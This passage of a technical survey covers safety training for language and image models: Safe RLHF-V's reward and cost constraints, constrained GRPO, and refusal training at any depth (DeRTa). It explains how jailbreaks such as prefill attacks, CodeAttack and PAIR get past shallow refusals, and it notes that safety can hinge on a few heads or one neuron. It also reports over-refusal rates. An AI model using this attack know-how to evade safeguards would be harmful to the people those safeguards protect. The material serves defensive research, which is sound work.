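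*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to images. Its dataset, BeaverTails-V, has about 32,000 prompts, each with an image and two answers. The images come from the Yandex search engine and cover 20 categories of harm, from cyberattacks to animal abuse. An open multimodal model wrote eight prompts for each image, partly using jailbreak techniques. For each prompt, the researchers picked a random answer from the outputs of five models and paired it with the least similar one. Few of the models produced short refusals, so the researchers added some from another model, at a ratio of 4%.

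Each pair of answers has one label for the more helpful answer and another for the safer one. Unsafe content is also graded minor, moderate or severe, because people disagreed about images when they could choose only between safe and unsafe. For pictures of dangerous behavior, the guidelines classify skateboarding in a public park as minor, parkour at dangerous heights as moderate and cliff jumping without safety gear as severe.

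Ji and colleagues also checked whether the images affect how often models answer unsafely. Qwen2-VL-7B gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails-V when it saw only the text and to 27.6% when it also saw the image. For SPA-VL, the rate rose only from 4.0% to 10.8%. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the increase was about the same for both datasets, so whether the images in BeaverTails-V have a larger effect depends on the model.

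### From two labels to a reward and a cost

The helpfulness labels train a reward model $R$ with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. The safety labels train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(C(x, y_m) - C(x, y_l)\right) - k\left[\log \sigma\left(s_m C(x, y_m)\right) + \log \sigma\left(s_l C(x, y_l)\right)\right],$$

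where $y_m$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one. The label $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful answer and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $k$ sets the weight of the part in brackets.

The comparison alone would teach the model only to rank answers. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the ranking unchanged, so a cost of 3 wouldn't show whether an answer was harmful. The part in brackets pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, which gives developers a fixed point for setting a limit. As written, this loss uses only the harmful or harmless label, not the severity grades, which were used for a separate guard model that filters requests and answers.

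### A limit on average cost

Let $J_R(\theta)$ be the average reward of the model's answers and $J_C(\theta)$ their average cost. The method comes from text-only work, *Safe RLHF* (2023). In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), with $d$ as the limit, the goal is

$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le d.$$

Gradient training can't enforce a condition like this directly, so developers turn it into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier:

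$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\left(J_C(\theta) - d\right)\right].$$

The two problems have the same solution. If the average cost exceeds $d$, the bracket after $\lambda$ is positive and the penalty grows without bound as $\lambda$ increases, so no model that breaks the limit can minimise the expression. If the cost is within the limit, the inner maximum is reached when the penalty is zero, which leaves only the reward.

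In practice, training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(\lambda + \alpha\left(J_C(\theta) - d\right),\, 0,\, \nu_{\max}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the model breaks the limit and falls once the model meets it. The upper bound $\nu_{\max}$ is an addition in Safe RLHF-V. Without it, the multiplier could grow so large that the model collapsed, which Ji and colleagues describe as a problem specific to multimodal training. They used PPO for the model updates and included ordinary instruction data to preserve general ability.

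Suppose the limit is 0 and the model can give one of two answers to a request. Answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, and answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of -1. With the penalty, A is worth $3 - \lambda$ and B is worth $2 + \lambda$. At the start, $\lambda$ is 0 and the model prefers A. A's cost is above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5, B is worth more and the model switches to B.

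A simpler method is to fix a weight in advance and train on the reward minus that weight times the cost. In the example, any weight below 0.5 leads to A and any weight above it leads to B, but the developer has to know the threshold. The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. If the reward model gave 6 and 4 instead of 3 and 2, the threshold would be 1, and a weight of 0.7 that had worked before would now favor the harmful answer. An adjustable multiplier would keep rising until the cost fell.

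A limit on the average cost also has a weakness: it permits harmful answers as long as very safe ones offset them. In the example, once the model always gives B, its cost is well below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls and A becomes attractive again. The best solution under the limit is to give each answer half the time, for an average cost of 0 and an average reward of 2.5. Choosing $d = -0.5$ would only reduce A's share to a quarter.

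Safe RLHF-V's objective, as first stated, requires every answer to have a cost of at most 0, but the training procedure limits only the average cost. Training doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even that limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out for the text version. That paper replaces the limit on the average with a condition that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another alternative, which compares whole distributions of costs so that a few very safe answers can't offset harmful ones as easily.

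### Results against training on one goal

Ji and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B with Safe RLHF-V. For comparison, they trained the same models with PPO and DPO on either the helpfulness labels or the safety labels. GPT-4o compared each tuned model's answers with the untuned model's. The table shows how often the tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B won, so 50% means no change.

| Test prompts | DPO on safety labels, safety | Safe RLHF-V, safety | Safe RLHF-V, helpfulness |
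|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-V | 79.3 | 57.9 | 77.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 76.6 | 72.0 | 77.4 |
| SPA-VL | 76.2 | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| VLGuard | 91.0 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| VLSBench | 66.7 | 61.1 | 81.4 |

Safe RLHF-V made LLaVA-1.5-7B and the two other models both more helpful and safer on all five sets of prompts. DPO on the helpfulness labels made LLaVA-1.5-7B much less safe on BeaverTails-V, where it won only 23.5% of the safety comparisons. DPO on the safety labels made the same model safer than Safe RLHF-V did on all five sets, and PPO on the safety labels reached 95.7% on BeaverTails-V. For Qwen2-VL-7B, however, Safe RLHF-V beat safety-only DPO on at least two sets, SPA-VL (68.3% to 63.4%) and VLGuard (78.0% to 59.6%). Safe RLHF-V balances the two goals, but it doesn't reliably produce the safest model.

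These numbers are hard to interpret because of how GPT-4o judged the answers. Ji and colleagues built their own evaluation set from BeaverTails-V and applied their own scoring instructions to all the prompts, including those from the four other benchmarks. The instructions give a plain refusal a score of 0 for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a refusal with an explanation counts as safer than one without. In one case, the models were asked how to manipulate colleagues without being noticed. The untuned model said it couldn't assist, while the tuned model called manipulation unethical and offered tips on communication and empathy. GPT-4o rated the tuned model's answer both safer and more helpful. It may well be the better answer, but the untuned model's refusal wasn't harmful.

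A win rate also doesn't show how often the tuned model still gives harmful answers, because it only compares two models. Since the tests consist mostly of harmful prompts, they don't measure over-refusal.

The study also doesn't compare separate labels with a single label for overall quality, which would best test the value of separating them. Each of its PPO and DPO baselines learned from only one of the two goals. The text-only PKU-SafeRLHF study did make that comparison, with both kinds of label on the same pairs. Ji and colleagues found that three language models trained on separate labels had win rates 3 to 6 percentage points higher on helpfulness, and 0.4 to 6 points higher on harmlessness, than models trained on a combined label. But the models with separate labels also used a different algorithm, Safe RLHF instead of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the labels may not account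 for the whole improvement.

Ji and colleagues found clearer support for the adjustable multiplier when they compared it with fixed weights on images. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B from several starting values of $\lambda$, either keeping $\lambda$ fixed or letting it adapt. The win rates for safety and helpfulness both stayed near 70% from every starting value when $\lambda$ adapted. They varied widely when it was fixed, and extreme values produced gibberish.

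### GRPO and the multiplier that disappears

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works without PPO's critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If the answers receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with the same clipping as PPO. GRPO has become a common way to train models that reason before they answer.

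Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tried to add safety limits to GRPO. The limits apply to two rates that a developer can understand directly, rather than to an abstract cost. The model should help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. Each limit has its own multiplier. A frozen Qwen3.5-4B model reads the request and the answer as text and estimates the probability that the answer gives harmful help or refuses.

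For a harmful request, the reward is $1 - p_i$, where $p_i$ is the estimated probability that answer $i$ is harmful. The penalty subtracts another $\lambda p_i$, so the total reward is $r_i = 1 - (1+\lambda)p_i$. Putting this into the formula for the advantage gives

$$r_i - \bar{r} = -(1+\lambda)(p_i - \bar{p}), \qquad s = (1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p),$$

$$A_i = \frac{-(1+\lambda)(p_i - \bar{p})}{(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{std}(p)} = -\frac{p_i - \bar{p}}{\mathrm{std}(p)}.$$

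The multiplier cancels out of the advantages. For example, if two answers have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 when $\lambda = 0$, and 0.2 and -1.4 when $\lambda = 3$. The gap and the standard deviation are both four times as large with the higher multiplier, so the advantages are 1 and -1 in both cases. A larger multiplier should make harmful requests count for more in the update than harmless ones, but it can't if GRPO rescales the rewards in every group of answers to the same spread.

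The cancellation is exact because the reward and the penalty use the same harm score. If the scores differ, the multiplier can still have some effect, but it made no useful difference in Han's experiment. Even with corrected harm scores in the penalty, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the training estimate of harm stayed above the limit. The trained models gave harmful answers to 10.2% of held-out requests, compared with 8.9% for standard GRPO without any limit.

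One way to keep the multiplier is to leave out the division by $s$. The other, proposed in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), is to standardise the reward and the cost separately within each group and apply the multiplier afterwards, so that the rescaling doesn't cancel it.

### A scorer with the wrong average

Keeping the multiplier was not enough, because the scorer's estimates were also wrong on average. On harmless training requests, the scorer estimated a refusal rate of 18%, but the true rate was 2% according to a stronger judge model. Because the estimate was above the 10% limit, the training procedure kept raising the penalty for refusals, although the model was already well within the limit. The penalty also discouraged refusals of harmful requests, which made the harm limit harder to meet.

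The scorer was still good at ranking two answers by harmfulness. Developers usually judge scorers by this ability, and ordinary GRPO requires nothing more because it only compares answers within a group. A limit, however, also depends on the scorer's average. If that average is too high by $b$, a multiplier that settles between its bounds holds the true rate at $\varepsilon - b$ instead of the intended $\varepsilon$. Here that would be $0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06$, a refusal rate that no model can reach.

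Han confirmed this by distorting another scorer's scores without changing their order. When the distortion raised the scores, both multipliers climbed to their upper bound of 10 in every run. When it lowered them, the limits appeared to be met from the start, the multipliers fell to zero, and the model was no safer than one trained without a limit.

### The two-channel repair

The repair keeps the raw scores in the basic reward, where they preserve small differences between answers, and uses corrected scores in the penalty and the multiplier update. The corrected scores come from a mapping fitted to answers that the judge model has labelled. About 200 labels for each question reduced the average error to about 0.01. Using corrected scores in the basic reward as well would make the results worse, because the mapping has flat steps that give different answers the same score. In a test with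 the other scorer, this change raised held-out harm from 5.7% to 7.0%.

Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B with LoRA on 120 harmful and 200 harmless requests and tested it on 1,037 harmful requests from four benchmarks. Han measured over-refusal on 100 held-out harmless requests from MOSSBench. The table shows averages over three training runs, in percent.

| Advantage | Limits | Held-out harm | Over-refusal |
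|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | None | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| Standard GRPO | Corrected scores | 10.2 | – |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | Raw scores | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | Corrected scores | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| No division by $s$ | None | 13.1 | 2.3 |
| No division by $s$ | Raw scores | 11.9 | 1.3 |
| No division by $s$ | Corrected scores | 6.1 | 4.0 |

Both repairs are necessary. Correcting the scores didn't help standard GRPO, and preserving the multiplier helped only slightly with raw scores. Together they cut the harm rate on held-out data to 4.8% and did better than standard GRPO in all three runs. On HADES, a test that hides harmful intent in images and wasn't used in training, the harm rate was 12.8%, compared with 28.9% for standard GRPO and 48.4% for the untuned model.

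Over-refusal on MOSSBench rose from 1.3% to 4.0%. Han also reports a rate of at most 2%, but this includes 300 harmless requests from another benchmark that the model almost never refused. The harmless training requests also came from MOSSBench, so the model may refuse more often elsewhere. Still, the second limit seems valuable. Instructing the untuned model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, almost as low as the best trained version, but it then refused 25% of the harmless MOSSBench requests.

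The gains may be smaller for models that are already safe. When Han repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the limits, the repaired method left it unchanged, while using raw scores raised its harm rate from 3.7% to 4.7%.

### What still depends on the cost model and the limit

With separate goals, developers state how much harm they will accept, and the weight is found during training. Han's experiments suggest that this is useful, even though a fixed weight can do just as well. With the other scorer, held-out harm was 7.6% with an adaptive multiplier and 8.1% with a fixed weight of 2. But Han took that weight from the multiplier's peak in the adaptive run. A fixed weight of 1.42, where the multiplier had settled, gave 12.0%, and a weight of 2 worked less well with the Qwen scorer.

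A limit on harm depends on a cost model that measures harm accurately, and harm seems harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 preference pairs, Safe RLHF-V's reward model picked the more helpful answer 82.2% of the time, while its cost model picked the more harmful one only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. With 30,000 pairs, the cost model reached 80.4% and put 89.7% of answers on the correct side of zero.

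Images make the measurement less certain because Han's scorer is not given them. It often works anyway, since a model that complies with a harmful image tends to name what the image shows. But a judge with access to the images rated 12.6% of one repaired model's answers harmful, compared with 7.1% for the text-only judge, so whether that model meets a 10% limit depends on which judge is right. A human annotator's labels for 200 answers from the study agreed more closely with the text-only judge and implied a rate of 8.2%, but one person's labels aren't enough to show which judge is right.

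The limit also applies only to the training requests. Han chose harmful requests that the untuned model sometimes complied with and sometimes didn't, so their harm rate is a poor guide to the rate among real users. Standard GRPO's harm rate on the held-out requests was 8.9%, already below the 10% limit that the other models trained under. Stricter limits led to safer models, with held-out harm rates of 12.0% under a 20% limit, 7.6% under 10% and 6.5% under 5%. These results come from single runs, however, and in one of the three runs with a 10% limit the gain was only 0.2 points.

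Developers who don't want to choose a limit can rank the goals instead. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, start from the problem that adding two advantages can reverse the more important one. If an answer has a safety advantage of -0.5 and a helpfulness advantage of 1.2, the sum is 0.7, and training reinforces an unsafe answer. When the two conflict, their method replaces the sum with

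$$A_{\text{safe}}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\frac{\alpha\,|A_{\text{help}}|}{|A_{\text{safe}}|}\right)\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of helpfulness. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The factor in brackets is always positive, so helpfulness can weaken the safety signal but not reverse it. With $\alpha = 1$, the example gives about -0.01. Training no longer rewards the unsafe answer, but it hardly discourages it either.

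Yuan and colleagues report that this method made LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B safer than Safe RLHF-V did on BeaverTails-V and MM-SafetyBench, while keeping helpfulness competitive. The method needs no multiplier, but the developer has no target rate to check the finished model against, and it still relies on a model to identify harmful answers.

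## Can a model be trained to refuse partway through an answer?

Text-only models, at least, can be trained to refuse partway through an answer. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse in its first few words or not at all. Decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), introduced in 2024, trains it to switch to a refusal at any point in an answer. DeRTa cut the average attack success rate on LLaMA3-70B from 70.6% to 8.8%. The tuned model also refused 64.0% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but it refused fewer after the researchers added 200 borderline requests to its training data. Later tests found that a simpler method protects less well as the harmful text before the refusal gets longer. No study appears to have trained a multimodal model with DeRTa, and nearly all the evidence on refusing partway through comes from text-only models.

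### Refusal position bias

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), which introduced DeRTa, recorded where refusals occur in the answers of two released text models. Under six kinds of jailbreak, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct refused 480 of 800 queries, and 478 of those refusals began within the first five tokens. For LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, 441 of 443 refusals began that early. A model that didn't refuse immediately almost never refused later, a pattern the researchers call refusal position bias.

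They trace it to the training data. In standard safety data, words such as "Sorry" and "I cannot" come at the start of the answer. The data has no examples of an answer that begins to comply and then stops, so SFT never trains the model to do this.

The bias matters most when the danger becomes clear only as the model answers. CodeAttack, one of the six jailbreaks, disguises a harmful question as a programming task, and the question becomes readable only as the model completes the code. A model that decides whether to refuse at the first token therefore decides before the question is readable.

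It also means an attacker only has to get past the first few words. In a prefill attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that supplying 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates on AdvBench from about 100% to below 10% in several text models.

### The two terms of the DeRTa loss

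Each DeRTa safety example consists of a harmful request $q$, a safe answer $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat{r}$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta\left(r \mid q, \hat{r}_{<k}\right)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{r}|} \log P_\theta\left(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat{r}_{<t}\right)\right],$$

where $\hat{r}_{<k}$ is the opening of the harmful answer, cut off at a random point between its beginning and its end.

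The first term is ordinary SFT with a harmful opening inserted before the safe answer. The opening varies in length, so the model is trained to refuse at different depths, but each example contains only one switch from harmful text to a refusal. The second term, called reinforced transition optimization, adds a switch at every position in the full harmful answer by training the model to predict the refusal token "sorry" as the next token.

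Harmful tokens appear in both terms only as context. The model is never trained to predict them, so it doesn't learn to write a harmful opening before refusing.

Suppose the harmful answer has four tokens, A, B, C and D. The table shows how the second term would apply to a model whose probability of refusing drops as the answer goes on. The last column, $1-p$, is the size of the gradient on the refusal token's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability.

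| Harmful text so far | Probability $p$ of the refusal token | Loss, $-\log p$ | Gradient, $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A B | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| A B C | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |

The losses add up to 7.01, and the last two positions contribute 89% of the total. Training therefore concentrates on the late positions, where an ordinary safety-tuned model is least likely to refuse.

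A model could also lower the second term without using the answer so far. Every context in that term begins with a harmful request, so raising the probability of "sorry" after anything that looks like one would lower the loss. Only the ordinary training data discourages this shortcut.

### Training data and results

The researchers trained four LLaMA3 and Mistral base models on 60,000 ordinary samples and 3,000 safety samples. The harmful requests came from BeaverTails, GPT-3.5 wrote the safe answers, and a deliberately misaligned version of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote the harmful ones. For comparison, they trained the same models with ordinary safety SFT on twice as many safety samples (6,000), because each DeRTa sample contains two answers. They used LoRA for the two large models and full fine-tuning for the small ones.

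People judged the answers to 200 harmful questions, or 50 for the two most resource-intensive attacks, PAIR and AutoDAN. The table shows attack success rates in percent. The average gives the six attacks equal weight.

| Model and training | CodeAttack | PAIR | JailbreakChat | SelfCipher | CompletingAttack | AutoDAN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, ordinary safety SFT | 86.0 | 76.0 | 41.0 | 51.5 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 70.6 |
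| With harmful openings only | 88.0 | 78.0 | 35.5 | 21.5 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 47.3 |
| With refusal at every position only | 28.0 | 36.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| With both (DeRTa) | 21.5 | 24.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, as released | 80.5 | 36.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct with DeRTa | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training a refusal at every position. Training on harmful openings alone worked well against CompletingAttack, which presents the request as a text to continue, but did not help against CodeAttack or PAIR. CompletingAttack succeeded 25.0% of the time against both this method and RecAug, a separate baseline that also trained on harmful openings. The best baseline against CodeAttack still failed in 73.0% of cases.

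The tuned models learned to refuse later in an answer. About 20% of refusal tokens in the ordinary model's safe answers came after the start, compared with 50% to 55% for the DeRTa variants. With the every-position term, 22.3% of answers had a refusal token after the thirtieth position.

The scoring could have exaggerated the benefit, because the judges counted an answer as safe if it gave too little information for the user to complete the harmful task, which favors a model that stops midway. But when the researchers counted any harmful step as a failure, they found that the DeRTa model had almost always refused before giving one.

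The method also worked on smaller models, which are closer in size to most of the multimodal models discussed. LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B often couldn't follow CodeAttack's instructions, so the researchers replaced it with GCG, an attack that uses a model's weights to compute a suffix for the request. The average success rate fell from 53.1% to 8.3% for LLaMA3-8B and from 54.3% to 15.9% for Mistral-7B. PAIR remained the most successful attack on both, at 24% and 44%. PAIR rewrites a request until it looks harmless, so the model may have less to recognize as harmful in the request or the answer.

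### Helpfulness and over-refusal

DeRTa had little effect on LLaMA3-70B's general ability. Its average on GSM8K (math problems), MMLU and AlpacaEval (general instructions) was 81.4, compared with 81.9 after ordinary safety SFT. The Instruct model's scores fell more, from 91.6 to 89.0 on GSM8K and from 97.8 to 94.3 on AlpacaEval. But those drops are relative to the released model, not a version given ordinary safety SFT on the same data. The 60,000 ordinary samples may have overwritten some of Meta's instruction tuning, in which case part of the loss is unrelated to DeRTa. Part of the safety gain could likewise come from the extra safety data.

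The tuned LLaMA3-70B became much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Its over-refusal rate on XSTest was 64.0%, compared with 18.8% after ordinary safety SFT. The general benchmarks did not show this increase. With VLGuard, 5,000 ordinary samples had been enough to prevent most of the over-refusal, but even 60,000 were not enough to do so here.

One possible reason is that the second term gives refusals much more weight than their share of the samples. A harmful answer of 200 tokens adds 200 refusal targets. The researchers applied 95% dropout to the refusal token for the fully tuned small models, which presumably removed most of these targets, but not for the large ones.

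Adding 200 XSTest samples to the training data reduced over-refusal to 18.0% but raised the average attack success rate from 8.8% to 13.2%. The researchers measured the 18.0% on the remaining XSTest samples, which have the same style as the ones used in training, so over-refusal on other borderline requests could be higher. A model can also be taught to give only the safe part of an answer instead of refusing.

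### Would preference training do the same?

DPO also trains on harmful answers, so it could in principle provide the same benefit. To test this, the researchers trained the ordinary safety-tuned models for another epoch with DPO, using the same safe answers as chosen responses and the same harmful answers as rejected ones. On LLaMA3-70B, this reduced the success of most attacks but didn't help against CodeAttack. On LLaMA3-8B, the average success rate over five attacks was 51.2% with DPO and 9.6% with DeRTa. CompletingAttack still succeeded against the DPO model 88.5% of the time.

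The difference between the losses helps explain this. DPO can raise the probability of the safe answer relative to the harmful one by changing only the first few tokens, and its loss doesn't explicitly train the model to refuse after a harmful opening, as DeRTa's does.

The DPO baseline may have been weaker than necessary. The chosen and rejected safety answers came from different models, and for ordinary requests the rejected answers came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues found that a model can succeed on pairs like these by recognizing the source of an answer. The comparison shows that adding harmful answers to the data isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't show how well DPO could do with better pairs.

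### Why do refusals cluster at the start?

The position of refusals in the data is the simplest explanation, but later work suggests that training favors the first few tokens for other reasons too. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three causes. People usually put a refusal first, and this habit carries over into the training answers. The KL penalty in preference training favors changing only a few tokens. Every token depends on the ones before it, so changing the opening is an efficient way to change the whole answer.

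Researchers call the result shallow safety alignment, meaning that the tuned model's predictions differ from the base model's mainly at the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to language models' tendency to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. Once an answer begins with "I cannot help with", even a base model can predict much of what follows. Tokens that the model already predicts well produce small gradients, so training mostly changes its predictions of the tokens that start the refusal.

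They make this precise under an idealized assumption. If the base model gives every later token in the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than

$$C\sqrt{2\epsilon},$$

where $C$ is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the scores. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, for example, the limit is $0.2C$. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradients at later positions stay small over a fixed number of sufficiently small updates, for both SFT and DPO.

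Real models fit the assumption only loosely. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but Lyu and colleagues describe the values as around 0.5, not close to 1. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the limit is $C$, which is too loose to explain anything. The researchers argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary language, where many wordings are possible, and present the measurements as support for a weaker version of the theory.

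The theory also explains only part of why prefill attacks succeed. It shows why SFT changes the later tokens of a refusal very little, but in a prefill attack the answer has already begun harmfully. Refusal-only SFT has no examples of this, so it doesn't directly train the model to refuse there, whatever the size of the gradients. DeRTa adds such examples, and their gradients are large because the refusal token is unlikely at those positions.

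In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also blame weak gradients at later positions, but attribute them to the longer chains of dependence between tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base versions was about 1.8 at the start of an answer and about 0.5 later. To finish the incomplete training, they penalized tokens to which the base model still gave a higher probability than the safety-trained model did. These were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful terms.

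The gains varied by model. The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% for Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues also compared their method with training on harmful openings. Prefill attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time after their method and 0.8% after training on harmful openings, so their more elaborate method had no clear advantage on that model.

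Safety can also be concentrated in a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that about 50 attention heads carry the safety behavior of Llama models and that altering a single neuron can be enough to disable it. A model could therefore be able to refuse at any point in an answer and still depend on a mechanism that is easy to disable. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) addresses both this weakness and the failure to refuse partway through an answer with a method called DeepRefusal, which trains the model on harmful openings and randomly removes the refusal direction from its activations during training, so that it has to learn to refuse without it.

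### Does deeper training hold?

Training on harmful openings helps, but it protects less as the opening gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues gave text models harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens and checked whether they refused within the next 50. After 500 tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B almost never refused. A version trained to refuse after harmful openings did so in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, and the average across models was about 40%. This training didn't increase over-refusal, which was 12.8% on XSTest versus 14.0% for the original model. The large increase with DeRTa may therefore come mainly from the every-position term, although the two studies used different models and data.

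Zhang and colleagues conclude that deeper training only moves the point of failure further into the answer. But they didn't test DeRTa, whose every-position term might be more robust. The DeRTa researchers cut training examples to 512 tokens for the large models and 1,024 for the small ones, so the term's range is also limited.

Lyu and colleagues tested a different weakness, in which harmful text appears after an answer has begun as a refusal. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways, adding ordinary data each time. The table shows attack success rates for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

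| Safety training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Within a refusal, 25 tokens | Within a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3 | 84.3 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 34.3 |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied positions | 6.5 | 21.2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Training on harmful openings reduced both kinds of failure but left the model much more vulnerable when the harmful text came later. For the last row, the researchers tried 32 positions for each example and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, a worst-case approach much like that of adversary-aware DPO. This largely solved the problem of harmful text within a refusal, but a 100-token passage at the start still succeeded about a fifth of the time. Both deeper methods had trained only on 50-token passages,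 which may be why longer ones succeeded more often.

Models that fail in these ways may still have an internal signal of harm. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. Using the model's activations at that point, a simple linear classifier separated harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the marker and letting the model continue also restored refusals in more than 95% of cases for most well-aligned models, without changing the weights. Much of the problem therefore seems to be that models don't act on a signal they already have. To address this, *REFLECTOR* (2026) trains models to review their own answers step by step, an approach closer to the reasoning methods discussed next.

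### Deciding before the answer instead

If the first few tokens largely determine an answer, developers can also use them for an explicit safety decision. In *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a text model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the word "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. GRPO rewards the model when its decision matches the conversation's known label and a reply follows. The training data consists of multi-turn conversations in which attackers spread a harmful request over messages that look innocent individually.

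The share of safe answers on five tests of such attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. General ability hardly changed, but refusals of harmless XSTest requests rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, another over-refusal test, both models refused more than half of the harmless requests.

The assessment gives the model some room to consider the request, which ordinary refusals don't. But the model still decides before it answers, so the method doesn't directly help when the danger appears only partway through the answer. It could be combined with DeRTa, which covers that case, though over-refusal would need close attention because both methods increase it.

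### What should carry over to multimodal models?

Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) provide the closest multimodal evidence in *The Safety Reminder*. They found that image-reading models under attack often begin a harmful answer and point out the danger only later. In two open models, the refusals moved toward the end of the answer as the researchers allowed longer outputs. They suggest that information from the image gradually enters the text as the model writes, which makes the danger easier to recognize.

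Their remedy resembles the first term of DeRTa. They put part of a harmful answer after an image request, add a few trainable vectors called a soft prompt, and train these vectors to produce a safe answer:

$$-\log \pi_\theta\left(y \mid x_q \oplus x_r \oplus x_s\right),$$

where $x_q$ is the request with its image, $x_r$ the harmful opening, $x_s$ the soft prompt, $y$ the safe answer, and $\oplus$ joins them in sequence. The model's own weights stay fixed. At regular intervals during an answer, a small classifier checks the model's activations and inserts the soft prompt if they indicate harm.

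Tang and colleagues report that this significantly reduced attack success on three safety benchmarks while preserving the models' usefulness. They added the classifier because the first token after the soft prompt often led to a refusal whether or not the request was harmful. The method shows that a multimodal model can learn to use a signal to stop partway, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning the weights would work as well or that the model would stop without the classifier. *SafeSteer* (2026), which also corrects answers partway through, likewise found that multimodal models can distinguish harmful from harmless inputs during generation.

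DeRTa's loss can be used unchanged with images, since the request $q$ can include one. Even text-only DeRTa training may help. *MMAligner* (2026) found that the average refusal rate of four open multimodal models fell by 31.61% when equivalent unsafe requests moved from text alone to text and image combined. If a model starts to answer such a request and names the dangerous object in the picture, the danger is then in the text, where the models refuse more reliably. For the bleach and ammonia photograph, a model trained to refuse at any position could stop once it had named the two chemicals.

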